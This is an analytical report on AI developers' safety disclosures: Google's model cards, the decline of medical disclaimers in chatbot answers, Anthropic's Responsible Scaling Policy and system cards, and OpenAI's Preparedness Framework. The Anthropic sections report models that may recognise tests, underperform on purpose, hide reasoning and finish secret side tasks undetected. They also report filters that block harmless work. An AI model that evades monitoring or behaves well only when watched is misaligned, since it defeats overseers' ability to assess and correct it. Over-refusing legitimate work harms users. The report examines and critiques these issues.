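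Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026 (van Weelie, *Google Releases Gemini 3.5 Flash*, 2026), and the company's list gives the same date for the model's card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Flash, published five months earlier, for known limitations. Google also relied mainly on its safety assessment of Gemini 3.1 Pro, because it had found no material increase in dangerous abilities. Yet it promoted the new model as better than 3.1 Pro at coding and autonomous real-world tasks, according to Engadget's *Google says Gemini 3.5 Flash rivals 'large flagship models'* (2026). Google ran extra tests on cyberattacks and said the model remained below the critical level, but it gave no scores.

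The claim made in July 2026 that Gemini 3.5 had no comparable report is only partly right. Gemini 3.5 Flash had a model card, published in May, but no full safety report like the one for Gemini 3 Pro. In late July, Gemini 3 Pro was still the only model with such a report on Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page. Google had promised a more powerful Gemini 3.5 Pro for June but shelved it, according to United Daily News.

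Later Flash cards also cross-reference earlier ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, the card for the August 2026 model, refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for details of hardware and data processing. This is sensible when nothing has changed, but a customer may have to open several cards to learn about one product.

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, with restricted access at first, according to 9to5Google. The list of model cards gives 13 October for Argon, but that is the date of the latest update, so it does not show whether a card was available on the first day.

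### Are length and timing fair measures?

It is fair to judge developers on when they publish a model card. Buyers need the card when they choose a model, and publishing results on the day of release shows that the developer had them by then. It does not show that the results affected the decision to release the model, and a card published on time may contain little new information, as with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

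Page counts are a poorer guide. Length mattered for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the ten pages Google added contained the warning about cyberattacks. But even the 17-page card has no test for bias, although the White House pledge specifically mentioned bias, and a single page of results would have told the public something new.

A specific result that makes the product look worse is a better sign of candour. Google published one for Gemini 3 Pro, reporting that the model broke the company's content rules 3.1 percentage points more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro on prompts with images. It described the extra violations as "non-egregious" and again did not publish the underlying rates.

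## Medical warnings in chatbot answers

Google's critics wanted to read its safety report, but most people who ask a chatbot about a rash will never look for one. If they learn about the system's limits at all, it is from the product itself.

A developer can put a medical warning in three places. Many chatbots show a notice near the text box, such as "AI can make mistakes", which stays the same whatever the user asks. The terms of use set out what the service is for, but a user can use the service for years without opening them. A warning inside an answer is harder to miss and can be specific to the question.

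A chatbot's terms can be much stricter about medical use than people would expect from using it. OpenAI's terms, as quoted by the news site Data Phoenix, exclude use "in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition". Anthropic's policy classes medical diagnosis and patient care as high-risk uses and requires a qualified professional to review anything Claude contributes, according to a company statement in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But someone who asks Claude about a lump late at night has no professional available to review the answer. Anthropic added that it trains Claude to acknowledge its limits when people ask medical questions, which outsiders can test by examining Claude's answers.

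### Counting disclaimers

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested models from OpenAI, xAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek for medical warnings. They collected 500 questions that patients commonly search for online, 100 each on symptoms, emergencies, drug safety, mental health and test results. For models that accept images, they added 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 images of skin conditions, with prompts such as "What does my mammogram mean?" They submitted every question and image three times to each model.

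The researchers counted a disclaimer only if the answer explicitly stated that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. Advice to see a doctor did not count. They used software to search the answers for typical disclaimer phrases and also reviewed the answers by hand.

On the written questions, 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model had a disclaimer. The average was 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for those from 2024 and 0.97% for those from 2025. The rate fell at each of the four developers for which the paper gives separate figures:

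| Developer | Disclaimers on medical questions | Disclaimers on mammograms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 26.3% (GPT-3.5 Turbo) to 0% (GPT-4.5) | 34% (GPT-4 Turbo) to 0% (GPT-4.5) |
| xAI | 6% (Grok Beta) to 0% (Grok 3) | 22.2% (Grok Beta) to 0% (Grok 3) |
| Google | 57.2% (Gemini 1.5 Flash) to 2.1% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 57.2% (Gemini 1.5 Flash) to 26.9% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
| Anthropic | 7.3% (Claude 3 Opus) to 1.8% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 15–24% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all image types) to 0% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |

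The use of disclaimers varied widely with the subject of the question. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had the highest yearly average, included one in 80.7% of its answers on mental health but only 0.3% of its answers to questions on drug safety, such as whether two medicines were safe together.

### Problems with the averages

The decline in disclaimers is real, but some of the headline figures are weakly supported. Sharma and colleagues estimated that the rate fell by 8.1 percentage points a year, the slope of a straight line through the four yearly averages. Without 2022, whose figure comes from a single model, the slope is about 5.7 points. The 2024 average also depends heavily on Gemini 1.5 Flash. If that year's nine models were weighted equally, it contributed more than six of the 7.5 points. Most of the others hardly ever included a disclaimer.

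The average for images has a worse problem, because it seems to conflict with the paper's own figures. Sharma and colleagues report that the average disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% for models from 2023 to 1.05% for those from 2025. But they also report that Gemini 2.0 Flash included disclaimers with 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. A simple average over the four 2025 models comes to about 10%. Google's rate on chest X-rays rose from 54.1% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68.8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Morton reports in *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams* that the journal version, published that October, repeats the 1.05% figure.

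The years in the study are the models' release years. The researchers did all the testing between February and April 2025, so the 2022 figure shows how GPT-3.5 Turbo answered in 2025, which may differ from what ChatGPT's first users saw. They used the programming interface meant for software developers, so their count leaves out any warning that a company's own app displays outside the answers.

### "I am not a doctor" and "see a doctor"

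For *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026), Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 in July 2025 on 227 real messages that patients had sent to online doctors about undiagnosed symptoms. Of the 908 answers, 97% advised the patient to consult a medical professional, at least if the symptoms lasted or got worse. Fewer than 1% had neither a disclaimer nor a referral.

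Grok 3 appears in both studies. It gave no disclaimers on the questions that Sharma and colleagues asked, yet 89% of its answers in the newer study plainly told the patient to see a professional, some of them urgently. Most of this gap probably comes from what the researchers counted. Reis and colleagues put disclaimers and referrals on one five-step scale and recorded only the highest step each answer reached, so an answer with "see your doctor" scored the same whether or not it also had "I am an AI". Their study therefore can't show whether disclaimers have come back. The questions also differed, and a message about a new, unexplained symptom invites a referral more than a general question about a drug does.

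All four models also gave stronger referral advice for more urgent messages, which a physician and a psychologist had sorted into three levels. DeepSeek V3 was the least careful, giving no referral in 7% of its answers. The researchers used GPT-4o to score the answers, including its own, and its agreement with two doctors on a sample ranged from moderate to substantial. They did not check whether the medical advice was correct.

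*Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of children's hip X-rays, is harder to reconcile with the decline. It defined disclaimers much as Sharma and colleagues did, but found them in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers. Sharma and colleagues found them in 11.7% of the May 2024 version's answers about mammograms and in none of the November version's. Differences in prompt wording, image type or how the researchers accessed the model could each explain some of the gap, so a single percentage for GPT-4o doesn't mean much.

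None of these three studies tested a model released in 2026. It is unclear whether the newest chatbots include more or fewer disclaimers than GPT-4.5 did.

### Health products and their small print

Developers moved further into health while disclaimers were disappearing from answers. OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026 and Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare four days later, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Both let people connect their medical records to the chatbot. Verily, a sister company of Google, had launched a health assistant in late 2025, and Microsoft followed in March 2026.

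OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) states the product's limit in one sentence: "It is not intended for diagnosis or treatment." The rest of the announcement describes what the product can do, such as explaining blood tests or comparing insurance plans. OpenAI reported that more than 260 physicians had reviewed its models' answers over two years, giving feedback more than 600,000 times. The company's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), published the same month, describes Americans turning to AI when they first feel unwell. Someone who feels unwell usually wants to know what is wrong, which is very close to asking for a diagnosis.

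OpenAI had expected to open the product to everyone on the web and iPhones within weeks, but it did not do so until 23 July, and then only for adults in the United States. By OpenAI's count, the number of people asking ChatGPT about health each week had by then grown from 230 million to more than 300 million. In *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI conceded that the chatbot "can still make mistakes" and encouraged users to verify important information and discuss medical decisions with their healthcare provider.

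In January, Health was a separate section of ChatGPT, but OpenAI found that over 70% of the health conversations of people with access took place outside it. The company now lets people use their connected records in any conversation. This is more convenient, but it makes a warning harder to place. A notice in the Health section would have missed most of these conversations, while a notice on every chat would also appear where the topic has nothing to do with health.

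OpenAI's executives made bolder claims in person than the company did in writing. At the July briefing, Ashley Alexander, its vice president of health products, claimed that its models could reason at a "better than clinician level", according to The Verge's *OpenAI is making big claims as it rolls out ChatGPT Health*. Karan Singhal, who leads its health work, said he would "temper" that. Alexander also repeated that ChatGPT is not for diagnosis or treatment. These statements can all be true, but a reporter who hears that a product reasons better than doctors is unlikely to lead with the warning.

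### Did better answers make the warnings unnecessary?

One innocent explanation for the decline in warnings is that models became more accurate, people had stopped noticing the standard warning, and developers or their training methods removed a sentence that did no good.

Some evidence supports the part about accuracy. Across the image tests, models that read the images more accurately tended to include fewer disclaimers, with a correlation of −0.64. OpenAI also says its newest models have improved. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*, Alexander told reporters that the latest GPT-5 models correctly send people to emergency care more than 99% of the time and avoid sending them needlessly 99% of the time. These results come from OpenAI's own tests. Even if they hold in practice, a 1% failure rate would leave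 10,000 people without the right advice if one million of those who ask about health each week had an emergency.

The first independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health, published in *Nature Medicine*, found it very poor at recognising emergencies, according to Tangermann, in *ChatGPT Health Is Staggeringly Bad at Recognizing Life-Threatening Medical Emergencies*. OpenAI's figures are more favourable, but OpenAI sells the product. Its figures may also come from later models, so the two results don't flatly contradict each other.

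A model's accuracy is also a poor guide to what its users will learn. Researchers at Oxford gave medical scenarios to GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, and the models identified the condition 94.9% of the time. They also asked about 1,300 people in Britain to work through similar scenarios using either a chatbot or ordinary sources such as Google. The participants named the right condition less than 35% of the time and chose the right action, such as going to a doctor, less than 44% of the time, according to The News International's *Is AI reliable for health advice?*. People who used a chatbot did no better than those who used a web search. Participants often left out details that the diagnosis depended on, according to *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (2026), a summary by the American Academy of Family Physicians. So a developer can't infer from a high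 test score that patients no longer need a warning.

The research that Reis and colleagues review is mixed on whether patients heed warnings. One study suggests that disclaimers alone barely change how people see or use AI content. But in an experiment with conversational assistants, people who heard a disclaimer were significantly more likely to contact a health professional. Millions of people ask chatbots medical questions despite the standing warnings, but this doesn't show whether the warnings make them more careful with the answers.

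Some of the warnings that disappeared had also been tied to medical risk. Sharma and colleagues found that models were more likely to include a disclaimer with high-risk images than with low-risk ones. GPT-4 Turbo included one 52% of the time with the mammograms most suggestive of cancer, compared with 34% overall. GPT-4.5 included none with any of those mammograms.

A less innocent explanation is that companies dropped the warnings because they put customers off. Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who studies how people interact with AI, suggested this to O'Donnell in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*. He argued that people worry less about false medical advice and use the product more when there are no disclaimers. His research found that people generally trust AI too much on health questions.

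In an audit of five chatbots in February 2025, experts rated 49.6% of the answers as problematic and 19.6% as highly problematic (HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026)). The auditors had picked subjects that attract misinformation, such as stem cells and nutrition, so the rate for everyday questions may be much lower. But a newer model, ChatGPT-5.2, still invented between 18.2% and 50.0% of the references it gave when researchers asked about the skin condition rosacea, according to *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*.

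Researchers tested 20 models with false medical claims, according to Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'*. The models accepted about 9% of the claims written in casual language but 46% of those written in the formal language of a hospital discharge note. This kind of error matters for chatbots connected to people's medical records, because the records contain mistakes and a lot of their text is in that formal style.

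The evidence for the motive is much weaker. Pataranutaporn offered it as a possibility, and Sharma and colleagues could not determine which design changes caused the decline. Training models to give answers that people like could have reduced disclaimers without anyone deciding to drop them. OpenAI did know of the danger, since it had warned that users would check GPT-4's answers less. Yet GPT-4 included disclaimers in 16.5% of its answers, compared with 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

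Restoring the old disclaimer to every answer would not fix much. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* examined whether disclaimers appeared more often where answers about eye emergencies were more often harmful. For DeepSeek R1 there was almost no relationship, so a patient could not use its disclaimers to judge how risky an answer was. A referral that becomes more urgent as symptoms become more serious is more useful, provided the model recognises the emergency.

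That proviso is now before a court. The day before the July launch, a Florida man sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT's advice had delayed his treatment for a life-threatening blood clot in his lung. He wants the court to halt the health product until independent auditors verify that it is safe, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit* (2026). Asked about the case, Alexander replied that attributing people's medical decisions entirely to chatbots is an oversimplification. She's right that people have other sources, but OpenAI is best placed to find out how much its own answers matter. It could show a specific warning to some users and not to others, then ask both groups whether they saw a doctor. It reported no such experiment in either launch announcement.

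## Anthropic's Claude system cards and Responsible Scaling Policy

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a bad test result is supposed to change who can use a model and which questions it will answer, whereas a medical disclaimer leaves the product unchanged. The policy, released in September 2023, was the first safety framework from any AI company. Anthropic reports the test results in its system cards. Many of the admissions in the 2026 cards were about the tests, which often could no longer show whether a model was dangerous.

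### How the policy works

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, covers only catastrophic risks. It has four thresholds:

| Threshold | What a model could do | What Anthropic says it will do |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain a weapon capable of catastrophic damage, and use it | Filter dangerous requests and answers, vet users who want exemptions, keep looking for jailbreaks, guard against theft |
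| Novel chemical and biological weapons (CB-2) | Stand in for world-leading specialists, so that a well-funded team could develop and use a new weapon | Apply protections at least as strong to more subjects, and advise policymakers on specific threats |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Report on the model's abilities and behaviour, the monitoring and the overall risk |
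| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Run ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development, test the model's behaviour |

Anthropic would count the pace as doubled only if developers made two normal years of progress in one, which is more demanding than it sounds. If in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, the overall gain is ninefold, so doubling the pace would require a gain of $9\times 9=81$ times in a year. It must also be plausible that AI doing the research caused much of the increase in pace.

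Anthropic's staff test a new model against these thresholds, and a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, approves its release. Every three to six months the company also publishes a Risk Report on all its public models. Internal experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough and what it means for further releases. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees. They need approval from both only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the dangers that other companies' models already pose.

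An outside review of a Risk Report is required if the trust asks for one, or if a model has crossed the automated research threshold and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers could not judge the risk. Anthropic also commissions a yearly outside check on whether it followed its procedures, but this check does not cover whether its decisions were right.

### How Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause

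Until February 2026, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to train or release models without adequate safeguards. The first version of the policy grouped those safeguards into AI Safety Levels, each with a list of required controls.

Anthropic loosened parts of the policy, for plausible reasons, well before it gave up the pledge. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Outsiders would not otherwise have known this. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, on the grounds that hurried tests were worse. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stronger ASL-3 protections, it widened the group of insiders that its security was not required to stop.

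By early 2026 the thresholds were hard to apply. On 10 February Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force for automated research, but added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the release but thought Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and might not give the right answer for Opus 5.

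Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect two weeks later. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer promises to follow the industry recommendations alone. It still promises to delay training and release in two situations, both of which involve a model that has crossed the automated research threshold:

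- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the risk. It must then match their protections.

Anthropic had not judged that any of its models up to Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, had crossed that threshold, so neither promise could have delayed any of the releases described below.

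Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the best models. According to MarketNews's summary of the announcement, Anthropic also found the thresholds less clear than expected and the highest safety levels almost impossible to meet alone. The old pledge was weaker than many people assumed because Anthropic could always revise it.

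*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, on balance supports Anthropic's change. It argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments the company won't follow in practice, though the benefit depends on how Anthropic carries out the change and how other companies react. This argument is right but incomplete. A pledge to stop is most useful when stopping is expensive, and competition makes it expensive. If every leading developer reasons as Anthropic does, none will stop first.

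In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz welcomes the risk reports, which he says often reveal embarrassing or alarming things. But he worries that a company could game such a report, and that tests and audits may have no "teeth".

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic also delayed the early training of its next model from November to January and said it would wait 14 days before using newly trained AI to research future models. Amodei described the training delay as a proactive step rather than a response to a particular danger.

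This is decent evidence that Anthropic will accept costly delays even when no rule forces it to. It is less reassuring about the policy, which had no threshold requiring the pause and has none for ending it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find that out.

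### Known weapons yes, novel weapons no

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. In the system card, Anthropic treated the model as having crossed the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons but not the threshold for novel ones. Most of the reasoning is in the card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic found that the two models differed only modestly.

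Anthropic wrote that it was difficult to say "with full confidence" whether Mythos 5.1 passed the threshold for known weapons, so it assumed that the model did. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable. On virology questions that include images, it scored 0.58, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. These results are weak evidence of whether a novice could do the laboratory work, but assuming that the model passed is sensible when the required safeguards already exist.

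The finding on novel weapons depends much more on judgement. A model crosses this threshold if it can replace one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred. Anthropic asked experts to develop catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rate its help from 0 (no better than a textbook) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). None of them gave it a 4. The biologists' median score was 2. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

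Anthropic concluded that the model fell below the threshold because it rarely had new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, was badly calibrated on technical questions, and made mistakes that took expertise to catch. For example, it presented guesses about yields and doses as actual figures, and it dismissed practical obstacles until users challenged it. Opus 5.5 did not improve on several of these weaknesses, so Anthropic reached the same conclusion about it.

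One experiment suggests the opposite. A partner, Frontier Design Group, gave five teams 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using language models, and two of the five biologists specialised in plant disease. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they could not have finished without the model.

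That looks much like a model replacing scarce expertise. Anthropic agreed that generalists had largely closed the gap in this exercise, although the specialists still noticed technical trade-offs that the model missed. The result doesn't settle the question, because the teams were planning a defence on paper, there were only five of them, and a plant pathologist is not one of the few hundred people the threshold concerns. But it shows that the answer depends heavily on where Anthropic draws the line between help and replacement.

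Anthropic revised the CB-2 threshold in May 2026. The threshold had previously concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Now a model must be able to replace a world-leading specialist throughout the whole process. Anthropic called this a clarification. Two weeks later it released Mythos 5, which it placed below the threshold even though it thought the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" without safeguards. The model would have been less likely to fall below a threshold based on the help it could give.

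An outside review by MCNAIR emphasizes that the Mythos 5.1 finding depends heavily on labour-intensive exercises with human experts. These probably provide the best evidence available, but they are slow and small, and in this exercise the three chemists disagreed by three points on a five-point scale.

A different finding might not have changed the release of Opus 5.5 very much. When a model crosses the novel-weapons threshold, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more areas of biology. It had already done this for Mythos 5, and it gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded safeguards as the public versions of its Mythos models. This is a cautious way to handle an uncertain result. Anthropic recommends a stricter standard for the industry, which would probably require security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing the model. It does not promise to meet that standard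 on its own.

### What the tests could not show

A test is saturated when models score so well that it no longer separates a safe model from a dangerous one. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model Anthropic assessed under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the model's system card, it saturated many of the concrete tests, so the conclusion that catastrophic risk remained low rested partly on judgement calls. Two months later, Anthropic said its decision on novel weapons was much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models.

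Some tests have other flaws. In one, a model has to design DNA fragments that would get past DNA sellers' screening. Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens. But Anthropic warned that the automatic grader may reject designs that would work and pass others that would not, and said it plans to drop the test.

A model may also recognise when it is being tested and could behave well only then, so a good score would be weak evidence of how it treats customers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that this awareness may be more common, and models better at acting covertly, than the company believes. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found no sign that the model was deliberately underperforming or hiding a long-term plan. But it also reported that the model was among the best it had tested at controlling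 what it writes in its reasoning and at finishing secret side tasks undetected, which makes the lack of such signs less reassuring.

Anthropic sometimes assesses a model by comparing it with the previous one. In the Opus 5 system card in July, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from the model's misaligned behaviour as very low, partly because it had given Fable 5 the same rating and Opus 5 was no more capable overall. It raised the rating to low in August, after Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Comparing models saves a lot of work, but a mistake in assessing one can carry over to the next.

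Claude takes part in its own assessment. The August Risk Report and the Mythos 5.1 card both include Claude's review of Anthropic's conclusions, which might catch errors but is not independent. Anthropic also interviews its models about their welfare, meaning whether they have experiences that could go well or badly for them, and has them rate how they feel about their circumstances. Mythos 5.1 gave mildly positive ratings but often added that its training alone might explain them, a possibility that makes such ratings hard to interpret.

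Outside testing provides a limited check on Anthropic's own assessments. METR (2026) tested whether Opus 5.5 could dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, using five tasks over ten business days. Anthropic reported that the results were consistent with its own finding that the model had not crossed the automated research threshold. METR was not paid, but Anthropic could review and edit its summary before METR signed off on the final text. METR also said it had not set out to verify whether Anthropic complied with any threshold in its policies.

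The launch announcement includes less about these weaknesses. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best scores of any model so far on the company's automated test of behaviour, and concedes that its alignment testing "still has limits". It omits a less favourable result from the system card, though both results can be true. In the system card, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model it evaluated in its tests of coding and computer use. It ran those tests without the extra safeguards in its products.

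### Mythos for vetted users, Fable for everyone else

Anthropic's findings about weapons and cyberattacks have had the clearest effect on how it releases models. It sells its most capable models in two versions built on the same underlying model. Selected users get Mythos, which has looser restrictions, and the public gets Fable, which has more safeguards.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Who could use it | Restrictions |
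|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | June | Selected partners | Looser in biology and cybersecurity |
| Fable 5 | June | Paying subscribers and software developers | Many biology questions go to an older model, Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 5 | July | General public | Relatively relaxed on cybersecurity |
| Mythos 5.1 | September | Vetted people and organisations | Looser in biology, with cybersecurity to follow |
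| Fable 5.1 | September | General public | Same biology safeguards as Fable 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | September | General public | Same biology safeguards as Fable 5.1; most cybersecurity tasks go to Opus 4.8 |

The partners got Mythos 5 through a programme called Project Glasswing, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article. Biologists can apply to a Life Sciences Verification Program for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also uses Mythos 5.1 to run Claude Security, a product that scans software for weaknesses. Every business on its Enterprise plan can use the product and so benefit from the model without direct access to it.

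Test results affected how tightly Anthropic restricted each Opus model. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5.5, Its Most Powerful Model Yet* reports that Anthropic gave Opus 5 relatively loose limits because it was less capable of exploiting security flaws. Opus 5.5 was about as capable as Mythos 5.1 in biology and cybersecurity, so Anthropic launched it with tighter protections. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that the company plans to give more verified security professionals wider access.

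This caution inconveniences legitimate users. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, calls the range of biology questions that sent Fable 5 users to the older model "sometimes comically" broad. Users also had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. Anthropic admits that its filters for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 block some harmless work, and says it is trying to reduce this. A student who asks about a common virus and gets an answer from a weaker model has reason to be annoyed, but wrongly letting through a request for help with a weapon could do far more harm, so it makes sense to accept many mistakes of the first kind.

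At least one restriction on access came from outside Anthropic. Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stopped on 12 June, within days of their release, after a US government export-control directive, according to *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a page by the software vendor Bike4Mind. By 24 July Anthropic was calling Fable 5 its most capable general-access model, which suggests that access had resumed.

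### Societal effects in the cards

Anthropic's cards report tests of more social effects than OpenAI's recent image cards. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic tested political even-handedness, stereotypes about social groups, election integrity, child safety, and conversations about suicide and eating disorders. It reported that Opus 5.5 gave slightly more even-handed political answers than Opus 5, scored slightly lower on election integrity (within the margin of error), and performed similarly on child safety and mental health. The Mythos 5.1 card has no section on jobs, wages or energy use, though Anthropic studies work in other research, such as its Economic Index.

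When one of these results is bad, Anthropic can fix the product and release it anyway. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models, and could improve on child safety. It dealt with most of this by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions Claude receives in Anthropic's own app. This is quick and may work well in the app, but companies that build their own chatbots on Claude write their own instructions, so their users may not benefit.

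None of these results would require Anthropic to stop a release under the Responsible Scaling Policy, which leaves such concerns to Anthropic's usage rules and its research on society. Anthropic is free to pause for any reason, so it could still hold back a model that did badly on child safety, but the policy sets no score at which it must.

Manipulation is a partial exception. Anthropic wrote a second framework, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet California's law and the European code of practice, and it includes a threshold for harmful manipulation. In one test, a version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual training to refuse harmful requests ran a simulated covert influence campaign and scored within the range that Anthropic associates with the threshold. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive, because the test seemed saturated and the targets were simulated people, and it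 released Mythos 5.1. Both objections are reasonable, but when a result on known weapons was inconclusive, Anthropic assumed the worse answer, and it did not say that it had done the same here.

Anthropic can write precise promises. Under its current policy, it maintains a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. In February 2026 it set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method that found jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. The goal named a subject, a product, a date and a way to measure success. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished on 6 October, after comparing its automated system with reward programmes it had run from April to September. Another goal, a policy framework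 on the pace of AI development, is due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The Roadmap covers security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and a study of Claude's effect on wages does not obviously fit under any of them.

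## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's policy is the Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023 and rewritten in April 2025. OpenAI said then that its tests had shown that none of its models could yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity, even without safeguards. Less than a year and a half later, it released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it placed at the framework's highest level of danger, and by the end of that month it had cancelled the release of the next version.

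### Three dangers, each with two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", which means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tests its models most closely in three "tracked categories", each with two capability thresholds. A model that reaches the High threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, and one that reaches the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger.

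| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Helps a person with basic technical training make a known weapon | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological one with lab equipment and no human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or invents and carries out a new kind of attack when given only a goal |
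| AI self-improvement | Helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research, for example by making progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months |

OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a model at the High level. It must also protect the model from theft during development. At the Critical level, it also needs safeguards against severe harm during development, even if it does not plan to release the model.

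In 2025, OpenAI had not decided what those Critical safeguards would be, and its rule in all three categories was to halt further development until it had specified them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, pointed out this gap. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. Outsiders could check whether the update came before then, although "expect" is weaker than a promise.

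### What the 2025 rewrite changed

In the 2023 version, OpenAI scored each model's risk after accounting for its safeguards. It could release a model only if the score was "medium" or below, and develop it further only if the score was "high" or below. The 2025 version dropped the lower levels and assessed a model's abilities separately from the risk that remained after safeguards. Still, under both versions OpenAI could sell a model with dangerous abilities if it judged the safeguards good enough.

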